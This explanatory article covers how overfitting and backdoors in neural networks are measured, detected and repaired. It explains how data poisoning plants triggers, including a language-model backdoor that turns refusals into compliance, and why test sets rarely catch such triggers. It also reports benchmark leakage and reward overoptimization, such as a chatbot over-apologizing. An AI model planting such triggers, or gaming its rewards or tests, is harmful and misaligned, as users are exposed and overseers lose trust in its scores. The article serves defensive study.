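# Backdoors and overfitting in trained neural networks: how they are detected and repaired, and where the methods fail

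## Overfitting and backdoors: what each fault is

Overfitting and backdoors are two faults that a neural network can have while it seems to work well. A network has overfitted when it fits peculiarities of its training data that do not hold for new data of the same kind. A network has a backdoor, which many researchers call a "trojan", when it contains a hidden rule that produces a chosen behavior whenever the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. Overfitting usually happens by accident, whereas someone normally plants a backdoor deliberately. Statisticians have had ways of measuring overfitting for decades, but the tools for finding backdoors are newer and much less reliable. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists hidden backdoors as an open problem.

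### How a network comes by its behavior

A neural network is a function, written $f_\theta$, with many adjustable numbers called parameters, $\theta$. It takes an input $x$, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a prompt, and applies a long chain of simple arithmetic to produce an output, such as a label or the next word. Most of the parameters are weights, which set how strongly one intermediate number counts toward the next. A modest image classifier has a million or two parameters, and large language models have billions. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is useless.

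Training changes the parameters in a loop, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) breaks into steps. The computer runs some training examples through the network and scores the outputs with a loss function, a formula that gives a large number for bad outputs and a small one for good outputs. It then works out the gradient: for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter went up a little. Finally it moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

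$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L,$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent. In practice each step uses only a small random batch of examples, and the loop runs many thousands of times.

People write ordinary software as explicit instructions. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a neural network has inscrutable weights instead, and that no short patch will make it error-free. This makes a network harder to check. A reviewer who suspects a secret password in a conventional login program can search the source code for the line that compares the input with the password. A network has no such line, and if it contains a rule of that sort, the rule lies in the joint effect of many weights.

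The training loss depends only on the training examples, and gradient descent lowers it in any way the parameters allow. Fitting noisy or unrepresentative examples lowers the loss, and so does fitting examples that an attacker planted.

### Overfitting as a gap between two errors

What people want from a classifier is few mistakes on inputs it has yet to meet. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, make this exact. Let $P$ be the distribution from which inputs and their right answers come, and let $L(y, f(x))$ be the loss on a single example. The risk is the average loss over everything $P$ could produce, and the empirical risk is the average over the $n$ training examples:

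$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[L(Y, f(X))], \qquad \hat R_n(f) = \frac{L(y_1, f(x_1)) + \cdots + L(y_n, f(x_n))}{n}.$$

Training reduces $\hat R_n$. Nobody can compute $R$, because nobody knows $P$, so developers estimate the generalization gap, $|R(f) - \hat R_n(f)|$, by testing the model on held-out data (examples kept out of training).

Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on its training data and 85% accurate on 10,000 held-out images. If the loss counts mistakes, the training error is 1%, the test error is 15%, and the gap is about 14 percentage points. Chance moves the measured test error by roughly 0.7 points either way, too little to explain the gap, so the two accuracies are enough to show that the classifier overfits.

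Those figures are made up, but real ones look similar. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a small version of the Inception image network, with about 1.6 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Without the usual measures against overfitting, it reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. They then replaced every training label with a random one, so the labels no longer had any relation to the pictures, and retrained the network. Training accuracy was again 100%, but test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing gives with ten classes, so training accuracy alone could not distinguish the useful network from the useless one.

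Overfitting is a gap between training and test accuracy, not high training accuracy itself. When Zhang and colleagues randomly cropped the training images, the same network still got 100% of them right, but its test accuracy rose to 89.31%, so the gap shrank. Introductory texts sometimes define overfitting by training accuracy alone. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026), for example, uses the word for being "super-accurate" on the training set.

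### A backdoor as a second thing to learn

Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that controls a building's door. It works properly, except that it also lets in anyone wearing one particular piece of jewelry, which the person who planted that rule knows to wear.

Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, put the definition in two equations. Let $\tau$ be the operation that adds the trigger to an input, $y$ the right answer for $x$, and $y_t$ the answer that the attacker wants. A backdoored model satisfies

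$$f(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f(\tau(x)) = y_t .$$

An attacker gets there by training for both at once. For language models, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, write the attacker's objective as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,L_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta(x_c), y_c) + \lambda\, L_{\text{BD}}(f_\theta(x_b), y_b)\,\big].$$

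The clean term is the usual loss on clean pairs $(x_c, y_c)$ and preserves normal behavior. The backdoor term is the loss on triggered inputs $x_b$ with the attacker's chosen answers $y_b$. $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the backdoor term.

This looks as if the attacker must control the training code, but that isn't so. Suppose a fraction $\rho$ of the training examples are poisoned, meaning that an attacker altered or added them. The plain average loss over the whole set is then $(1-\rho)$ times the clean loss plus $\rho$ times the loss on the triggered examples, which is the same objective with $\lambda = \rho/(1-\rho)$. With 1% poison, $\lambda$ is about 0.01. The person running the training minimizes the backdoor term without knowing that it exists. (Attackers have other routes too, direct editing of the weights among them.)

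*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an attack on a language model that refuses harmful requests. The attack trains the model further on 400 harmful requests followed by refusals and 400 that contain a trigger and are followed by compliance. The trigger almost never occurs in natural text, so the easiest way to lower the backdoor term of the training objective is to learn a shortcut from trigger to answer that ignores the rest of the prompt. The clean examples reinforce the refusals. The two parts of the objective barely compete because they apply to different inputs.

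Researchers accordingly judge a backdoor by two figures, which Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define as probabilities over held-out test data:

$$\text{CA} = \Pr[f_\theta(x) = y], \qquad \text{ASR} = \Pr[f_\theta(\tau(x)) = y_t].$$

Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behavior occurs. The attacker wants both to be high.

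ASR is best measured only on images from outside the target class. If one test image in ten already belongs to that class, an accurate model with no backdoor scores about 10%. Some triggers work on only one class of input, and these would look weak if ASR were averaged over every class, even if they never failed on the class they were meant for. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program called TrojAI, describes many such "class-conditional" triggers among the 19,264 models that the program built to test detectors. Computing ASR also requires the trigger, which the experimenter who planted the backdoor has but someone who has just received a suspicious model does not.

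The definition also leaves some cases unclear. Reese and colleagues note that when a network consistently gets one category wrong, it can be hard to tell whether it has a trojan or is just badly trained.

### Why a test set shows one fault and misses the other

Suppose that a trigger turns up by itself in one input out of a million. The chance that a test set of 10,000 items, drawn at random from the same stream of inputs, contains it at least once is

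$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00995,$$

or about 1%. In the other 99% of cases every test item is clean, and the backdoored model passes with whatever score it would have had anyway. Even in the unlucky case for the attacker, the trigger most likely produces one wrong answer, which lowers accuracy by 0.01 points. A model with 85% accuracy already has 1,500 wrong answers in that test set. Nobody is going to pick out the odd one.

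A bigger test set helps little, because a tester would need about three million items to have a 95% chance of including this trigger even once. The more basic problem is that even a tester who knew the true risk $R(f)$ exactly would learn almost nothing from it about the backdoor. If the trigger has probability $p$ under $P$ and the loss counts mistakes, the hidden rule adds at most $p$ to the risk, and here $p$ is one in a million.

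The attacker also chooses $p$. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), a notice from the agency that ran TrojAI, explains that a trigger must be rare in normal operation, or it would disrupt the system's usual work and make users suspicious. Alternatively, the trigger can be a natural feature that is present only when the attacker wants it, such as a military patch that makes a classifier mistake a soldier for a civilian. That trigger would be a poor choice if the test photographs included many soldiers with patches, so detection depends largely on which photographs the tester has collected. If the trigger is a long random string, $p$ is effectively zero, and no amount of ordinary test data will reveal the backdoor.

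Both faults usually come from the training data, and neither shows up in training accuracy. In the random-label experiment, the network matched every meaningless label and scored 100%. In a poisoned training set, the triggered examples carry the attacker's labels, so a model that has learned the backdoor is scored as correct on them, which if anything raises its training accuracy.

Overfitting raises the average error on ordinary inputs, which test sets measure well. A backdoor changes behavior on inputs that test sets rarely include, so it has little effect on the average. The two faults also differ in intent, which is probably the greater problem for anyone checking a network. An attacker can read the literature on detection and design the trigger to evade it, whereas noise in a dataset does not adapt to detection methods. The line between accident and intent is not perfectly clean, since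 networks can also pick up trigger-like weaknesses from ordinary data.

### What a checker may have to work with

How well someone can detect or repair either fault depends heavily on what they have to work with. Abbasi and colleagues distinguish defenders who can look inside the model from those who can only query it, and those who have the training data from those who have only the model. It also matters whether the defender has a reference model and some idea of what to look for.

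- The training data. A checker who has it can look for poisoned examples and can compute the training error. A checker who lacks it cannot even work out the generalization gap: a high test error then shows a poor model, without showing whether overfitting is the reason. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because, as Reese and colleagues explain, organizations that get a model from a vendor or a public repository often have little or no view of the data behind it.
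- The weights. White-box access means being able to read the parameters and the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to an output. It also lets the checker compute gradients, or train the model further.
- A reference model, that is, a comparable model known to be free of the fault. Reese and colleagues found detection significantly easier when the suspect model was a further-trained version of a clean model that the checker also had, because the checker could then examine the difference between the two sets of weights. Models that the program trained from scratch, each from its own random start, offered no such comparison.
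- Knowledge of the feared behavior. Someone who worries that a door will open for strangers can search for inputs that open the door. Someone who worries only that "something" is hidden has to consider every output the model could give.
- Outputs alone. A customer who reaches a model over the internet may be able to send inputs and read replies, and that is all.

Published methods differ greatly in what they assume the defender has, and comparisons of their results should take this into account. Mahmoud and colleagues found the internal features that their detector relies on by running a clean model and its backdoored counterpart on the same triggered prompts, which requires a reference model, white-box access and at least one known trigger. *CROW* (2024), a method for removing backdoors from language models, requires only the model and a limited amount of clean data. The defender doesn't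 need the full training set, a reference model or any prior knowledge of the trigger. The TrojAI organizers varied the conditions between rounds. Early rounds gave the competing teams a thousand or more example models to learn from, with and without trojans, while some later rounds supplied only one clean model and one poisoned model.

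## Measuring overfitting with data the model has not seen

A checker can measure overfitting with only the training data and some held-out examples, without the weights or any idea of what the model might have learned. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* reduces the method to splitting the data, allowing anything on the training part, and ranking models on the test part.

### The procedure and its margin of error

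1. Shuffle the data before any training and put part of it away as the test set.
2. Train on the rest. If there are settings to choose, such as the size of the network or the learning rate, compare them on a second held-out part, usually called the validation set.
3. Run the finished model on the test set once and count the mistakes.
4. Put an interval around the result, since another random test set would have given a slightly different number.

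The interval comes from an inequality of Hoeffding's. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if the model gets test item $i$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. If the $n$ items are independent draws from $P$ and the model does not depend on them, each $Z_i$ has mean $R(f)$, the true error. Write $\hat R$ for the average of the $Z_i$, that is, the test error. For any $s > 0$,

$$\Pr[\hat R - R \ge \varepsilon] \;\le\; e^{-sn\varepsilon}\prod_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(Z_i - R)}\big] \;\le\; e^{-sn\varepsilon + ns^2/8}.$$

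The first step is Markov's inequality, and the second is a standard bound for variables that stay between 0 and 1. The exponent is smallest at $s = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $-2n\varepsilon^2$. Errors in the other direction obey the same bound, so

$$\Pr\big[|\hat R - R| \ge \varepsilon\big] \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right side equal to $\delta$, the accepted chance of being wrong, and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

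$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 test items and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is $\sqrt{3.69/20{,}000} \approx 0.0136$, so the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error. For a classifier known to err about 15% of the time, the margin would be only 0.7 points. Hoeffding's interval is wider because it holds for any error rate. Halving the interval takes four times as many items.

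Now suppose that 1,000 models share the test set, all of them fixed before anyone looks at it. By the union bound, the chance that at least one estimate is off by $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the separate chances. We therefore allow each model a failure probability of $\delta/1000$, and the interval becomes $\sqrt{\ln(40{,}000)/20{,}000}$, or about 2.3 points. The number of models enters only through its logarithm, so a million models would widen the interval only to about 3 points.

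A test set can be shared by more models than Hoeffding's inequality implies. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) replaced the inequality with an exact calculation for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with 50,000 validation images. For models with 75.6% accuracy, 257,397 fixed models could share those images with every accuracy estimate within one percentage point of the true value, compared with about 550 under Hoeffding's inequality.

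### Why choosing by test score breaks the bound

All this assumes that the models do not depend on the test set. This assumption usually fails, because people who develop models look at a test score, change something and test again.

Repeated scoring on the same test set can inflate accuracy. In a made-up example, the test set has 10,000 items with yes-or-no labels, and a competitor who knows nothing about the labels submits 1,000 lists of coin flips. About 500 score slightly above 50%, and the competitor submits their majority vote. Each of these lists is right on an average test item with probability 50.4%, because the competitor selected them for scoring well on these same items, and voting adds up the 500 small advantages. The vote scores about 57% on the test set but is right only half the time on new data.

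The interval of 2.3 points was correct for the 1,000 lists, but it did not cover the vote, which is a new model that depends on the test labels. The competitor could have ended up with any of $2^{1000}$ votes, depending on which lists scored above 50%, and a union bound over all of them allows an error of about 19 points. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) turns this way of counting into a general guarantee that the test set remains more trustworthy the fewer bits it has revealed. Mania and colleagues give the general rule that the possible error grows like $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ for $k$ models fixed in advance, but can reach the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$ when earlier scores guide later choices.

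An honest analyst can overfit to held-out data by accident. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 attributes of random noise and a random label. The analyst kept only the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 that correlated most strongly in the training data. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. Checking the signs was a sensible precaution, but it used the held-out data to choose the attributes, so that data could no longer give an unbiased estimate of the classifier's accuracy.

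The obvious remedy is to use a fresh test set for the final measurement. Dwork and colleagues also offer an algorithm, Thresholdout, that gives the analyst only indirect access to the held-out data. If a model scores about equally well on the training and held-out data, the algorithm reports only that the scores are similar. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with noise added. In their simulation, this prevented overfitting to the held-out data.

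### Rebuilding two famous test sets

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same few test sets for almost ten years, so they had good reason to doubt the scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked the scores by building new test sets. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the same sources and labeling instructions as the originals.

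Every model was less accurate on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could not explain these drops, since the confidence intervals were only about one point either way.

Reuse of the test set is also an unlikely explanation. Later models lost the least accuracy on the new images, whereas reuse should have made them lose the most, because they had more opportunity to adapt to the old images. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concede that reuse could still have lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount.

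"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" favors the explanation that the new images were slightly harder. To test this, the paper compares three versions of the new test set, drawn from one pool of candidate photographs, that differ in how many paid workers had agreed that a photograph showed its class. Average accuracy was 11.8 percentage points lower than on the original test set in the version that most closely matched the original rate of agreement, 3.2 points lower in a stricter version, and 2.1 points higher in the version with the photographs that workers selected most often. All three versions had correct labels. Hoeffding's interval does not account for such differences, because it applies only to new data from the same distribution as the test set.

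Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked for test-set overfitting on a larger scale. Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, shows competitors their score on one part of the test set and decides the winner on another part that gives no feedback. In 120 competitions the two scores mostly agreed, and even among the top entries the difference was typically under one point. One exception had only 90 items in its public test set. Another had about 4,000, but they were all brain recordings from the same seven people, so they were far from independent.

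So real developers overfit the test set much less than the coin-flip competitor does. Part of the reason may be that their models resemble each other, since testing many similar models causes much less overfitting than testing the same number of unrelated ones. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent.

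### Networks that fit noise and still predict well

Three lines of work between 2016 and 2019 showed that neural networks do not follow the rule textbooks used to teach for predicting overfitting before any test. Under that rule, a model with too few parameters misses the pattern, one with too many fits the noise, and the best size lies in between.

In the random-label experiment, a network that classified real photographs well also learned meaningless labels perfectly. Zhang and colleagues got similar results on ImageNet, where a network matched 95.2% of more than a million random labels in 1,000 classes. They also randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The network still fitted every training label, right or wrong, and its test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels, up to 90%, the error rate of random guessing. When only some labels were wrong, the network learned the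 real pattern and also memorized the exceptions.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, then combined the old and new observations in one curve. As a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, as textbooks describe. The error peaks roughly where the model is just large enough to fit every training example, then falls again, a pattern called double descent. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* reported the same peak in modern networks, including image networks of varying width trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise. A similar peak can appear as training continues. For some model sizes, more training data increased the test error because it moved the peak to those sizes.

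Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Take $n$ training examples with $d$ independent Gaussian inputs, and when many sets of weights fit the data exactly, choose the set with the smallest weights. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the training answers then adds on average

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1}\ \ (d < n-1), \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n-1}\ \ (d > n+1)$$

to the squared error on new data. With 100 examples, that is $1.02\,\sigma^2$ for 50 inputs, $98\,\sigma^2$ for 98 inputs, $100\,\sigma^2$ for 102 inputs and $0.11\,\sigma^2$ for 1,000. When $d$ is close to $n$, essentially one set of weights passes through all the noisy answers, and it is usually a wild one. With 1,000 inputs there are infinitely many such sets, and the smallest is tame. (There is a second cost, which the formula leaves out: with more inputs than examples, the smallest weights also understate the real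 effects.)

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) shows when a model can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict almost as well as possible. The inputs must have a few strong directions that carry the real pattern and far more weak directions than there are examples. The noise then spreads over the weak directions, where it barely affects predictions. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that the effect generally disappears if the true relationship does not have the linear form the model assumes, and *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) notes that much less is known outside linear regression.

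According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because common practices such as stopping training early suppress it. With enough label noise, test error can also rise again after the second descent, and *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* found that medium-sized networks then do best.

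### Why counting parameters does not predict overfitting

Zhang and colleagues trained two networks of similar size on CIFAR-10, and both fitted the training set perfectly. The small Inception network, with 1.65 million parameters, had a gap of about 14 points between training and test accuracy. A plain network of three fully connected layers, with 1.74 million parameters, reached only 52.39% on the test set, a gap of about 48 points.

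The number of parameters limits which functions a network can represent, but modern networks have so many that the limit excludes almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters can fit any labels for $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, about 103,000 parameters are enough. Many functions fit the training data, and how much a network overfits depends on which one training finds. That depends on the architecture, the optimizer and the data.

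Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that old theory can handle this as long as it measures the right thing. Wilson's main tool is the union bound again, with unequal shares. Before seeing the data, give every possible model $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with weights that sum to 1, and let it use a share $\delta P(h)$ of the failure probability. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

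$$R(h) \le \hat R_n(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}},$$

where $\hat R_n$ is the error on the $n$ training examples. If simple models get most of the weight, a model that compresses to $C$ bits has $\ln(1/P(h))$ of at most about $C\ln 2 + 2\ln C$. The bound then depends on the compressed size of the model, however many parameters it had during training.

With 50,000 training examples, the bound limits the true error of a classifier that compresses to one kilobyte (8,000 bits) to at most about 24 points above its training error. Counting all 1.65 million Inception parameters at 32 bits each would raise that limit to 1,900 points, which is uninformative because error cannot exceed 100%. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels in ten classes cannot be compressed below about 166,000 bits. Its limit also exceeds 100 points, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee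 that it will generalize.

Wilson also reproduces the supposedly mysterious behavior without a neural network. A polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that grows with the power of each term, fits simple data sensibly and can still fit pure noise exactly. Wilson concludes that generalization never needed rethinking. Zhang and colleagues might reply that the theory in use in 2016 did fail their test. The dispute matters little to someone with a finished model, because 24 points is much looser than the 1.4 points that 10,000 held-out examples provide.

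### Test questions in the training data

Held-out data is hard to find for large language models. Developers train them on text from much of the public internet, and most benchmarks are public, so the questions and often the answers can end up in the training set. When this happens, which is called benchmark contamination, the test partly measures training accuracy, and a confidence interval will not reveal the problem.

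If a share $c$ of the questions leaked and the model answers all of those correctly, a model with true accuracy $a$ scores $c + (1-c)a$. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy (2026) searched for traces of 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and judged 13.8% of them contaminated. By the formula, a model with 70% true accuracy would then score 74%. Reddy estimates the inflation at 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the subject area. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-3 flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks as early as 2020.

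Finding a test question on the internet does not prove that a model learned it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) has more direct evidence. It gave four public base models (language models not yet trained as assistants) some solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. Some went on to write out other questions from the same test set. The paper counted a test item as leaked only if the whole question, any options and the reference answer matched, apart from capitals and spacing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in one case copied the misspelling "examble" from the original. The same kind of recitation can expose private text that a model has memorized.

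The researchers then recomputed each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval problems reproduced | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. Its adjusted score of 68.55 is better read as a lower bound than as an estimate of its ability, because it might well have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. But a model may also have trained on test items without reproducing them, and this method would miss those items.

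Testing a model on new or rewritten questions can reveal overfitting without having to catch the model reciting the test from memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also ran two current models on 89 software tasks and on versions with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. With only 89 tasks, Hoeffding's interval for each score is about ±14 points, although using the same tasks in both versions removes some of that uncertainty. The altered tasks may also be harder, as the new ImageNet photographs were. A model with no exposure to the originals would be a useful control, because its drop would measure only the change in difficulty.

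A third kind of evidence comes from what models write while they work. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line work, Kimi-K3.1-Pro mentioned grading rules it had not been given on 9 tasks, while its predecessor did so on 1. In one case, when the researchers asked it to list its instructions for a choral composition, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked. This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because choirs have conventional ranges that a model could guess. The increase between versions is harder to explain by guessing, but the numbers are small and an automatic judge did the counting.

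### Overfitting to a learned reward

Some tasks, such as making a chatbot helpful, have no answer key to train on. Instead, developers often collect human judgments about which of two replies is better, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. The reward model has learned from a finite sample, so it makes mistakes, and the chatbot's training favors replies that the reward model overrates. The chatbot can therefore overfit to the reward model, which researchers call reward overoptimization. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. A chatbot that starts apologizing for everything has overfitted to that reward model, much as the majority vote of coin flips overfitted to its test set.

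Measuring overfitting to a reward model requires the true quality of replies, and enough human judgments for that are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead treated a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, as the truth. They used its judgments of 100,000 pairs of replies to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold model's score. They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ replies and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

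The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of replies has moved from where it began. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with different constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method and proxy. For best-of-$n$ the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole improvement is gone. For reinforcement learning the peak lies at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The first formula also passed a real test: Gao and colleagues chose it from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

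Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score. Training on the same comparisons four times did not help, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, as one would expect if the problem is a limited sample. A penalty for moving away from the original model acted like early stopping and did not raise the peak gold score.

Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then adds an average of $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ points of gold score. This is less than one point but never negative, so at worst the gold score would level off. Since it fell, the proxy's errors must have been systematic, or at least much less well-behaved than this noise, in the region optimization reached.

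Later work found the same curve in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reported the curve for rewards based on written grading criteria. In its medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

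The rise is not guaranteed, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is always wrong by the same constant ranks replies perfectly and does no harm, while other errors can make true quality fall from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) may be an example of such a fall. The true accuracy of its legal-reasoning model fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while the proxy reward rose. Of 320 held-out questions, the model went from right to wrong on 141 by the end of training, and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

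Developers can slow overoptimization by collecting new human judgments on the changed model's replies and using them to retrain the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each further round helps less.

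## Finding what a model has memorized

The generalization gap is an average, so it reveals little about whether a model has stored one customer's card number or most of a novel. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a small language model of about 600,000 parameters. The researchers trained it on 5 megabytes of financial news, to which they had added one sentence containing a social security number. They stopped when the loss on held-out text was lowest, so by the usual standard the model had not been trained too long. Yet when they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model completed the number.

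### Scoring one example at a time

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define memorization by comparing models that had an example in their training data with models that did not. Let $A(S)$ be the model that results from training on a dataset $S$, and let $M$ be its score on example $x$, here the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it predicts correctly. Then

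$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)].$$

Suppose models trained with an email predict 90% of its tokens on average, and models trained without it predict 40%. The email's score is the difference, 0.50. A form letter might score only 0.01, with averages of 95% and 94%, because models trained without one copy can learn the text from other copies.

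The average of $\text{mem}(x)$ over all training examples is the expected gap between training and held-out accuracy, so the gap can be small even when the model has heavily memorized some examples. If 1,000 documents in a million score 0.9 and the rest score zero, the gap is 0.09 percentage points, which is too small to detect with a test on 10,000 items.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues estimated the scores by training 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so each document was in the training data for about 100 models and not for the other 300. In a collection of news articles, a press release in capital letters scored 0.65, a report about a student's suspension 0.28, and a templated notice about stock options 0.04.

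Training a frontier model 400 times is impractical, and the scores describe a training procedure more than any one finished model. They also miss text that appears many times in the training data. Removing one copy of a famous speech barely changes the model, so the speech gets a low score even if the model can recite all of it.

### Completing a passage from its beginning

Extraction tests work on a finished model. The standard version takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether its most likely continuation matches the other 50 exactly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead compute the probability that the model would produce the 50 tokens:

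$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1}).$$

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 99%, $p_z$ is about 61%. At 90% per token, $p_z$ is 0.5%, or one success in about 194 tries, and at 50% it is around $10^{-15}$. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if $p_z$ is at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric mean of 87% per token. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, $p_z$ was 35% with a version of Meta's Llama 1.

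The tester needs a copy of the suspected text and either the model's token probabilities or many samples. A match does not prove which document the model learned from. Phi 4's developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but it could still complete parts of one that quoted the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech. Text published after the training date makes a better control. The Llama models gave every passage in a novel published in 2025 a probability below $10^{-15}$, except for the copyright notice and some popular quotes.

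Failure to extract a passage is weaker evidence. Cooper and colleagues found more memorized text when they lengthened the prompt, up to 800 tokens, and a chatbot may decline to continue a text that it could recite. (Prompting of this kind also exposes leaked benchmark questions and, in some backdoored models, the poisoned training data.)

### Whole books

Cooper and colleagues ran their test on 200 books and 14 models with downloadable weights, starting a new passage every ten characters. This table gives the share of a book that lies inside at least one extractable passage, for three levels of $p_z$:

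| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
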